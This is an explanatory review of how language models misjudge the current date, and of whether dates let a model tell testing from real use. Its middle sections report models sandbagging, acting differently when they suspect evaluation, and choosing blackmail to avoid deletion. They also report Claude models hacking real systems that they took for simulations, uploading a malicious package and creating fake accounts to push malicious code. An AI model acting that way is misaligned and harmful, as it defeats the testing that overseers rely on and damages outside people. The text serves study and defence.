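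### Models that rejected the real date

The best-known failure involved Gemini 3. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released the model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, the model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways in the images. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model confirmed the news, accepted the date and apologised.

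Until then, all the evidence had come from the user, and a user can forge an article. Some doubt about the images was reasonable, but the model started from the wrong estimate of the current date. For a model with data up to 2024, November 2025 is a very likely present date, so Karpathy's claim should have needed little proof.

Users had described similar behaviour in the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model's written reasoning listed a typing error, a mistaken user, a test and a wrongly set computer clock as possible explanations, but did not mention that its own date might be out of date. The model replied that the day was 3 April 2024, apparently combining the user's day and month with its own year. Another user wasted time looking for a clock error because the model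 kept attributing an unrelated fault to the date. Others pointed out that the model had no tools by default on Google's site for developers, so it could not look up the date.

Access to search does not always solve the problem. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro read its reasoning on several questions about current news. The answers were mostly reasonable, but in its reasoning the model treated real search results as satire, forecasts or an invented scenario. The prompt stated the current date, and in one case the model took this as a further sign that somebody was testing it.

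A mistaken date can also affect the answer. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding agent offered to add references to a web page about a war, but all the links it added were invented. The agent's stated reason was that it had treated 2026 as the future, though a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several working links.

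These are anecdotes about particular versions of one company's models. They show that the failure occurs but not how often, because people post the strange conversations and not the thousands in which a model accepts the date.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration, 20 January 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares the company's published system prompts, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

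But the training data for both Claude 4.6 models ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so the model must have trained on some reports of it. Evidently, a model can also reject a recent fact from before its cutoff if it has trained on much more text that seems to contradict it.

### Why a later date might look like fiction

One proposed cause is that models learn from their training text how people write about later dates. Nobody writing in 2024 can report what happened in 2026, so a collection of text that ends in 2024 mentions 2026 only in plans, forecasts and fiction, apart from mistakes. The word counts in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* fit this account, because present and future verbs become more common than past ones when the year mentioned is near the end of the training data.

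A news report dated 2026 that describes events in the past tense looks even more like fiction. In training data that ends in 2024, every such report is invented or misdated. The model has learned this rule, but the rule stops working as soon as people start using the model, because the reports they give it in 2026 are usually genuine.

This explanation is plausible, but it applies to every model. If it were the whole cause, all models with a cutoff before 2026 should express similar doubt about 2026 dates, whatever examples their developers used for fine-tuning.

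### Swapping the fine-tuning answers

A 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, contradicts this prediction. The team wanted to explain why developers often can't remove an unwanted trait by deleting the fine-tuning examples that show it. One of the traits was "date confusion", where Gemini expresses doubt that it is really 2026.

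The team measured this with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and marked any doubt about the year. The score was the percentage of responses marked. A response with a correct summary was still marked if its reasoning called the document hypothetical, so the score doesn't show how often the doubt made an answer worse.

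Gemini 3 Flash showed the trait after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, reports that two Gemini models at this stage behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. The open model Olmo 3 did not show the trait after its own fine-tuning.

The team then took the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. It used the same prompts in every run but took the answers from different models:

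- Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Kimi K2.5
- GLM 5.1
- QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had written the original answers in Olmo's data

Date disbelief persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the others. The network and the prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. When the team randomly mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's original ones, the score rose smoothly as the share of Gemini's answers increased.

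The team then looked for the answers that mattered most, those that mentioned a date. Gemini or Olmo gave such an answer to 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
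| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |
| Prompts removed | Olmo | No |

Gemini's answers to these 734 prompts produced the trait on their own, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's prevented it. The score rose smoothly in the random mixtures, so swapping a random 7% of the answers should have changed it only slightly. Yet removing the 734 prompts, which seemed to be the source of the trait, had almost no effect.

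The two results are compatible because replacing the answers with Olmo's gave the model hundreds of examples of how to treat a date normally, whereas removing the prompts left nothing in the fine-tuning data that dealt with dates directly. After the removal, the model's behaviour on dates depended on what it had learned from the other 9,266 answers, and the trait came back if Gemini had written them.

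Google DeepMind suggests two ways the remaining answers could carry the trait. They might contain mild signs of it that the filter missed. Or the model might infer from them that it is supposed to be the kind of assistant that writes like Gemini, and that kind of assistant also doubts the date. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The team also swapped the answers to 2,327 prompts for which one of the models had mentioned that it might be in a simulation. This affected date disbelief no more than expected from the number of answers swapped. That result counts against a simpler explanation, that doubt about dates is just part of a general suspicion that the situation isn't real.

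### How much does pre-training explain?

The same pre-trained Gemini accepted 2026 after fine-tuning on Olmo's answers. The swaps therefore rule out one explanation the team had listed for date disbelief, that pre-training fixes it whatever the fine-tuning data.

In the run shown in the last row of the table, the fine-tuning data contained no answers that mentioned dates, so nothing directly taught the model to accept or doubt them. If the forecasts and fiction in the pre-training data were enough to cause disbelief, the model should have shown it in this run, but it did not.

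Pre-training may still be necessary for the trait. Every run with swapped answers started from Gemini 3 Flash, so nobody knows whether a pre-trained Olmo model would learn to doubt dates from Gemini's answers. Another useful test would be to train the same network on text that includes genuine reports from 2026. If Gemini's answers then failed to produce disbelief about 2026, the trait would depend on both stages of training.

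The experiment also doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the training answers, acquired the habit of doubting the date. It did so more often than the model trained on its answers. It may have learned the habit from an earlier Gemini model's answers, which would fit the complaints about Gemini 2.5. An early model could have picked it up from forecasts and fiction in pre-training, and later models could have inherited it through fine-tuning. Wrong self-reported cutoffs may spread from model to model in the same way.

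Gemini may not be as unusual as the comparison with Olmo suggests. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reports a quick test of two of Google's open Gemma models and one Qwen model. The Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than the Qwen model did. The test was informal and used different prompts, so it can't establish how common the trait is, but it is a reason to run the 800 prompts on many more models.

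### When the system prompt contains a date

In many open models, the chat template, which is the code that turns a conversation into the model's input, automatically adds the current date from the computer's clock to the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested how this date affects six models on tasks whose correct answers did not depend on it. The tasks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and following instructions.

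No date tested from 2024 to 2026 significantly lowered any model's accuracy compared with the baseline date. Changing from one of these dates to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the switches mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, and changing only the number of questions processed at once switched about as many. Most of this effect is therefore probably due to sensitivity to tiny changes in the input rather than to what the date means.

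The system prompt for the two Llama models in the test stated a cutoff of December 2023 on the line above the date, and all these dates were later than that. So a post-cutoff date doesn't disrupt a model's work in general. But tests with timeless questions can't show whether the model would treat a news report from 2026 as true.

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most damaging dates in any year up to 9999. Only the Llama models lost a significant amount of accuracy, up to 36.5 percentage points. The harmful dates included some in 1342, 1941, 1963 and 3846. Given these dates, the models mostly refused to answer, and often remarked on the mismatch between the date and the cutoff.

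The objection makes sense for a date in 1941, because no model can have training data from after the present date. If the Llama models were comparing the stated cutoff with the present date, moving the cutoff to before 1941 should have reduced the loss, and for the smaller model it removed most of it. But moving the cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61% of the loss, even though that cutoff is still later than 1941.

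The exact wording of the date mattered too. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried every year up to 9999, the larger model lost at most 5.2 points on the two tests where it had lost 28.1 and 36.5. If the model were reliably checking the year against its cutoff, changing the day would not have made such a difference.

### What developers tell newer models

Anthropic now gives its models both dates and explains how to use them. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that its website and apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. The API doesn't include this prompt, so programmers have to add the date themselves. The same model may therefore be given the date in Anthropic's app but have to guess it in another company's product.

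According to the 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of May 2026. The prompt instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. Like an as-of query, this separates the date of the model's knowledge from the date of the question. For matters such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. If a user describes an event after May that the model can't check, the model should neither confirm nor deny it.

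That instruction would have prevented the argument with Karpathy if the model had followed it. But a model that declines to confirm anything recent is little help to a user asking about a true report, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra already tend to underestimate what they know.

Opus 5's prompt directly states that Anthropic released two other models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It adds that this notice is the model's only source for these events and that the model should confirm them if asked. Like the sentence about the president in the older prompt, the notice covers one fact that the model might otherwise deny, and doesn't change how the model treats later dates in general.

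A system prompt shows what a developer wants and may be a response to past failures, but it doesn't show how well the model follows it. Nobody appears to have published results on DeepMind's 800 prompts, or a comparable test, for the models released in the second half of 2026.

Such a test would also need dates well after a model's release. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1 September as that model's release date, so its first users wrote to it only two months after its training data ended. But Anthropic won't retire that model's successor, Fable 5.2, before 9 November 2027, and by then people will be giving Fable 5.2 documents from more than 16 months after its cutoff.

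## Can dates tell a model whether it is being trained, tested or used?

A model that sees a document from after its cutoff could infer that it is no longer in pre-training, which can't have included that document. This matters for safety because developers test a model to predict how it will behave in use, and the prediction fails if the model can tell testing from use and behaves differently in each. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

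### From a date to a conclusion

The argument that dates reveal real use has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The text in pre-training dates from before the cutoff.
2. People use a released model after its cutoff.
3. So if the input contains verifiable information from after the cutoff, the model is probably in real use.

The premises are true almost by definition. The word "verifiable" is needed because anyone can type "3 March 2026", but a large set of consistent news reports is hard to fake. A genuine report from after the cutoff rules out pre-training. The conclusion also requires such a report to be evidence against testing and later training, and the argument for that is much weaker.

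Tests also take place after the cutoff, since developers test a model once they have trained it and other researchers keep testing it after its release. Many tests include the current date automatically. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used sets of evaluation software and found that none sets a fixed date for the chat template to insert. If the template reads the computer's clock, a mathematics question published in 2021 reaches the model with today's date, just as a real user's question would. A date well after the model's release is slightly better evidence of real use, since the public can't use an unreleased model, but the model would have to estimate its release date too.

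Testers can also invent a date, or train the model to believe a false one, and the model may not recognise that the belief was implanted. An invented date can reveal a test, as it did when GPT-5 mini was running a simulated business. The test gave the date as 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's programming interface had told the model it was 17 September 2025. The model noted the conflict in its reasoning and considered asking whether to simulate a start in 2026. The clue was that the two dates disagreed, since both were later than the model's cutoff.

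Later stages of training can include newer material than pre-training, which may be why some of GPT-6 Astra's training data is newer than its reported cutoff. In reinforcement learning, a model may also work on computers whose clocks show the date of the training run. A model that treats every post-cutoff date as a sign of real use could therefore mistake training for real use.

### How a wrong expectation reverses the evidence

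Let D mean that the input contains a post-cutoff date. Leaving training aside, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model is in use and not in a test:

P(use | D) / P(test | D) = [P(use) / P(test)] × [P(D | use) / P(D | test)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before the model takes the date into account. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often such dates appear in use than in tests.

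Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of use, and that a post-cutoff date appears in 95% of uses and 50% of tests. The odds become

9 × 0.95 / 0.50 = 17.1 to 1.

A post-cutoff date raises the probability of real use only from 90% to about 94%, because such dates are common in tests too. If only 5% of tests contained one, the odds of real use would be 171 to 1, and if 95% did, they would stay at 9 to 1. Testers can therefore remove this clue by making post-cutoff dates as common in tests as they are in use.

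Now suppose that the model wrongly expects such dates in only 5% of real uses. It applies the same rule and gets

9 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.9 to 1,

so it considers a test slightly more likely than real use. The table also shows what each model would conclude if there were no post-cutoff date.

| Expected share of real uses with a post-cutoff date | Odds of use if there is one | Odds of use if there is none |
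|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17.1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.9 to 1 | 17.1 to 1 |

With these numbers, the mistaken model concludes from a genuine date exactly what it should conclude from a missing one. A second recent document can make the error worse. If the model treats the two documents as independent evidence, its odds fall to 9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 1, which is about 11 to 1 in favour of a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often thinks it is in an evaluation when it is not. Its doubts about genuine dates could be part of the reason.

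### Can models distinguish tests from real use?

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, included an early test of whether models can distinguish testing from real use. Models had to identify the source of 400 prompts, 200 from real ChatGPT conversations and 200 from benchmarks. Most did no better than guessing. The wording of the question was part of the reason, since the strongest models did well when asked more directly.

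Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it more likely to treat the prompt as a test. To avoid this, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights (*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Their preferred probe reached 0.82 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, while ranking the prompts by length reached only 0.58. On four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests.

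A probe may detect the format of a test instead of its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real chat messages. She then had a language model rewrite the chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four possible answers. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts.

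When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, it made the first error only 7.2% of the time and never made the second. However, the prompts used to check the probe came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the collections without detecting anything more general about testing.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in six open models, but at least 93.9% of the models' responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness. In OLMo 3, the separation was already present after pre-training, so it didn't depend on training the model as an assistant. The model might simply have learned that benchmarks and conversations are different kinds of text.

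The evidence on whether this signal affects behaviour is mixed. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the six models mention evaluation more. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which probed 35 open models, found that adding such a direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models tested this way.

Nguyen and colleagues compared changing a model's activations with changing its prompt. They told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Changing the activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a note to the prompt to make the model aware of deployment recovered 83%. A date is also text in the prompt, so its effect could be much larger than the activation experiments suggest, but none of these studies tested a date on its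 own.

### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

A model might suspect a test because of the task it is given or because its surroundings seem artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of suspicion in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They had a language model summarise tasks from records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then gave the same tasks to models in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and made up the computer's responses.

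With the tasks matched, models could hardly tell which record came from the simulation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. Models did better when the simulated tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, since such requests are unusual in themselves. In these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it.

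A wrong date in a system prompt or on a computer's clock is a clue in the environment, and testers can correct it. But a correct date won't make a strange task seem ordinary. Dates probably matter most when the task is ordinary, because little else then distinguishes the test from real use. Souly and colleagues compared whole records, so their results don't show how much any date contributed.

### Suspicion can make behaviour better or worse

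Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments that support this concern, in which removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

Google DeepMind found a less consistent pattern in Gemini. The tests included office tasks in which meeting a target conflicted with acting ethically, a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by opening a file, and a scenario in which it could blackmail somebody to avoid being deleted. When its reasoning clearly described the situation as artificial, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

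The average hid two opposite patterns. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. This association doesn't show that the interpretation caused the behaviour, but it does show why a single probability of "being tested" is not enough to predict what a model will do. A date that looks false might suggest a safety test to one model and a harmless game to another.

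### Real dates that looked like part of a simulation

In 2026, models made this mistake while connected to real systems. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

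In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet simulated. Anthropic later showed a fresh copy of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the record. The copy judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its actions.

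An unreleased research model made a similar error. While checking whether the internet was real, it classified 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system. A copy that viewed the same evidence piece by piece classified 66% that way. The other two incidents were different, but both also involved a mistake about the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 mistook real systems for part of the exercise but did not describe them as simulated.

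The models misread dates, among other evidence. The research model considered whether the "real date" might not be June 2026, and whether it was in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 record and asked how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5% and cited a fake security certificate and a simulated clock. In later simulated tests, a model assumed the real year was 2025, so it took certificates dated 2026 as a sign of a simulation.

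*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident that AISI had with Mythos 5 in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, the model submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be approved. The researchers later asked models whether this programmer was real and listed the invalid reasons the models gave for answering no.

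In 12% of responses, one reason was that the date was 2026. But Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, so it should have expected that year. In another 1%, the reason was that independent sources agreed on the dates or other data, although agreement is evidence against a simulation. Dates were a minor factor. The most common reason, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, though many human programmers use such files.

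These cases resemble the reversal in the odds calculation, because the models treated genuine dates as signs of a simulation. Their prior odds may also have been wrong. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which could bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. If a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that its surroundings are real, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 raises those odds only to about 0.2 to 1. Even a model that interpreted the date correctly would still conclude that it was probably in a simulation.

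Correcting the date might not have prevented the attacks. Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, adding stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against the target in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. Both investigations suggest that the model favoured whichever interpretation let it finish the task. If so, it may have used the date to justify a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

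The incidents also show that a model can have a real internet connection during a test. The models correctly believed they were being tested, but their actions affected real people. In one of AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 concluded from a security certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but the simulator had made up the certificate and everything else. A model that receives all its evidence as text can't fully verify a date or a certificate.

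### What happens when only the date changes

Very little research separates the effect of dates from that of other clues. *Dating the Model* (2026) used identical prompts for nine models and changed only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. It measured how well the models answered questions, wrote programs and translated, but not whether they classified the prompts as tests.

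Zahran and colleagues also tested how changing only the date affects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They collected jailbreaks that worked on a small Llama model, and switching to another date between 2024 and 2026 made 15% to 32% of them fail. The jailbreaks may have failed through the same sensitivity to tiny input changes that affected the model's other answers, so this result doesn't show that the date made the model suspect a test. The researchers also note that developers can train a model to behave differently depending on the date in its input.

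Studies of evaluation awareness have the opposite gap. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) changed only a short note before each request and measured how often four models refused in six languages. The notes described ordinary use, routine logging, review by a safety team or formal safety testing, but none contained a date.

The same method would work for dates. Researchers could give a model the same ordinary tasks with no date, a date before its cutoff, one soon after and one two years after. They would have to adjust clocks and documents to match each date, because conflicting dates are themselves a clue. They could then compare the probe's scores, how often the model mentions a test, and how it behaves. Post-cutoff dates should make the model less likely to treat the tasks as a test if it associates those dates with normal use, and more likely if it associates them with fiction.

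## Can the missing timestamps be supplied from outside the model?

A model's weights hold no timestamps, but the software around the model can keep them. This matters most for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many sessions. An agent starts every session with the same weights, so anything it needs from earlier sessions must be included in its prompt. Some developers include the whole history. Others use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of texts and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. If a fact has changed, both methods can give the model the old and new versions without indicating which is current.

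*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) measured how often models give outdated answers, using 130 real software fixes that each changed a single value, such as a function's name. Yadav wrote the old and new values into otherwise identical sentences. With ordinary retrieval, a model that had to answer gave the old value 36% of the time. Having a language model re-sort the search results didn't help (38%). A store that closed the old record when the new one arrived cut these errors to almost zero. But Yadav's company makes this store. The 130 fixes are also the 18% of a larger set that the company's software could read cleanly, so the result shows that closing records works once the facts have been extracted correctly.

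### From a message to a dated record

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a commercial memory service that keeps both valid time and transaction time. Its core is Graphiti, open-source software that stores facts as links between people, places and things. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts from a message, such as "Alice takes penicillin".
2. The model dates each fact, using the time the message was sent to turn phrases like "two weeks ago" into dates. Each record has four timestamps: the start and end of its valid time, and the start and end of its transaction time.
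3. The model compares the new fact with related ones. If two facts contradict each other and their valid times overlap, the software ends the older fact's valid time where the newer one's begins.
4. When somebody asks a question, the software searches for relevant facts and puts them in the prompt with their valid dates.

The second step doesn't depend on the model's own sense of the year, because the message supplies a date. But Zep instructs the model to use the message's date as the start date of any fact stated in the present tense. If Alice says on 15 March that she takes penicillin, the fact is recorded as starting that day, even if she has taken it since the 1st. For many facts, valid time is therefore just a copy of the message's date.

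Zep passes only the valid dates to the answering model, and *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises it for ignoring time during the search. Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, do filter by both times. For a question about date v, answered from what was on record on date r, their store keeps a record if

true from ≤ v < true until, and on record from ≤ r < on record until.

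An open end counts as later than any date. This is an as-of query, but the agent's search tool lets it choose only v.

### A medication that changed in April

*TOKI* (Ziming Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a store lists Alice as taking penicillin from March, and on 15 April somebody enters amoxicillin. Suppose she started penicillin on 1 March, the day it was recorded, and switched to amoxicillin on 10 April. The town clerk's method for the mayors would produce three rows.

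| Row | Medication | True from | True until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penicillin | 1 March | open | 1 March | 15 April |
| 2 | Penicillin | 1 March | 10 April | 15 April | open |
| 3 | Amoxicillin | 10 April | open | 15 April | open |

Suppose someone asks what Alice was taking on 12 April. The filter returns row 1, penicillin, if it is set to what was known on 13 April, and row 3, amoxicillin, if it is set to what was known on 20 April. Someone investigating why the agent gave advice about penicillin on 13 April needs the first answer, and Alice's doctor needs the second.

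The systems detect and resolve the contradiction in different ways. TOKI looks for two records with the same person and relation, different values and overlapping valid times. It then applies one of four rules: prefer the latest entry, prefer the entry with the higher confidence, wait for confirmation (for example, from a clinician), or follow a fixed policy.

*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Liuyin Wang, 2026) describes Engram, which resolves clear cases by rule and uses a language model only for ambiguous ones. Engram is unrelated to the *Engram Injection* experiment. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) relies mainly on lists of relations that can't hold at the same time, such as "friend of" and "enemy of", and gives precedence to the later document. These lists would miss Alice's change, because the relation stays the same and only the drug differs, but an optional check by a language model could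 catch it.

As described, none of these systems writes row 2. Zep and Engram add an end date to the old record, which treats the contradiction as a change in the world. After 15 April, the penicillin record has an end date of 10 April, so a simple filter for what was known on 13 April about 12 April finds nothing. The software would have to account for the end date being added only on 15 April.

TOKI and post-graph-rag end the old record's transaction time, as if correcting a mistake. They can answer both questions about 12 April, but a plain filter for what Alice took in March, as known on 20 April, skips the penicillin record. TOKI keeps the old fact in an audit log, and post-graph-rag returns it if the user asks for superseded records. A late report of a real change means that the world changed and that the record must be corrected, which is why the clerk needed an extra row. *TGMS* (2026)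 describes an agent database with separate operations for retracting and correcting a record.

Another problem with letting a language model resolve contradictions is that it may resolve the same one differently the next time. If it picks one of two facts with probability p, two independent decisions disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. TOKI saves the first decision and reuses it. In Ziming Wang's test, TOKI's decisions were consistent across all 245 repeats, while those of five versions without saved decisions differed 17% to 20% of the time on average. Without saved decisions, rebuilding the store could change what it appears to have contained in March.

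### What the tests measured

Three of the systems have published results on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model received the whole history and when it received only what the memory system retrieved.

| System | Answering model | Whole history | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | GPT-4o | 60.2 | 71.2 |
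| Engram | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| post-graph-rag | Gemini 3.6 Flash | not reported | 94.0 |

The authors all tested their own systems, using different answering models and graders, so the systems can't be ranked. Engram used about an eighth as much text as the whole history. But a version that put Engram's extracted facts in front of the whole history scored 83.4%, so the improvement seems to come from the facts and not from the shorter prompt. Ziming Wang claims no advantage for TOKI in answer accuracy, and comparisons with three other memory systems on 50 questions found no clear difference.

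Extracting facts can also lose information. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti independently and found that Graphiti's rewritten facts dropped wording that stores of raw text had kept.

Rajah had four models answer questions from the same stored facts, with and without a prompt that included the dates when each fact held. Adding the dates raised the average score from 49.6% to 88.1% on questions about order and duration, and from 66.3% to 82.7% on questions about updated facts. Scores on questions about a single conversation barely changed, as Rajah had predicted. A fault, since repaired, left some retrieved passages out of the prompt in these runs, but it affected both conditions.

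LongMemEval doesn't test as-of queries. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by asking what a fact's value was at an earlier date. Its store answered 69 of 93 such questions, compared with 74 for a model that received the whole history and 27 for Mem0, a memory system that overwrites old values. Many of LEDGER's failures occurred because the extractor had missed the first mention of a fact, so the store had nothing for the earliest dates.

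Islam and colleagues wrote the test themselves, and they assume that a fact becomes true when somebody states it. If a user says "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER gives the migration the date of the message. The test therefore can't show whether a system distinguishes when a fact became true from when it was stated.

Filtering by date can hide the right answer. Niksarli and Baheti's store first retrieves the 100 records most similar to the question, then removes those with the wrong dates. Of eight questions about time, the right answer was in the top ten results for three with the date filter and five without it. The sample is tiny, but the likely cause is that old versions of other records take up places in the first 100.

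### Do models obey the dates they retrieve?

The chats in LongMemEval are invented, so a model can't have learned different answers in training. A harder test of retrieved dates is a question to which the model already has its own answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly without help, then gave it a document with the old advice.

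Given only the document and its year, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%, though some of that increase comes from obeying the instruction. Larger models weren't reliably less likely to make this error. Given one outdated document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) also reports that models given outdated or conflicting text can do worse than models given none.

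The models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. But a model might have given the current answer without the document, so this doesn't measure how often a document overrides an outdated answer.

To isolate the effect of dates, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals with a known date of change. Take a legal guide telling American courts to defer to federal agencies' interpretation of unclear laws, which was right until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. The same guide is a good source for a question set in 2022 and a bad one for a question set in 2025. The researchers kept the document and question the same, changed only the date on which the question was set, and calculated

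(share of old answers while the document applied) − (share of old answers afterwards).

Scores range from 0 for a model that ignores the dates to 1 for a model that uses them perfectly. When the prompt gave only the document's date and the question's date, the difference was small. When it also stated when the document stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. A Llama model with 70 billion weights switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

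The researchers then copied the activations at the question's date from one prompt into the other, which transferred most of the preference for the old or new answer. Some of the attention heads involved also helped compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models seem to have compared dates in the prompt using a general ability to compare quantities, which doesn't require them to have stored dates for what they learned in training.

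This is encouraging for bitemporal memory, because it records the end of valid time, which the larger models needed. But a store can supply an end date only after the change has been recorded. Sorting search results by publication date helps less. In the same study, a method that favoured recent documents reduced the errors by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, helped little when dates were missing, and could favour outdated documents when dates were wrong.

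When a model's answer conflicts with a record in an external store, only the record has a date. Suppose the store's record that A is mayor was last confirmed in October 2023, and the model learned from articles written in 2024 that B is. The model's answer is newer and should be used. If the store instead has a record from 2026 naming C, that record should be used. Trusting the newer source would settle both cases, but nothing in the weights dates the model's answer.

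The model's knowledge cutoff is only a rough substitute for the missing timestamps, because a model may still favour an older fact over the one that held at the cutoff. Software can't reliably detect when this happens. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect automatically when a model knew the newer office-holder but favoured the older one, and their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

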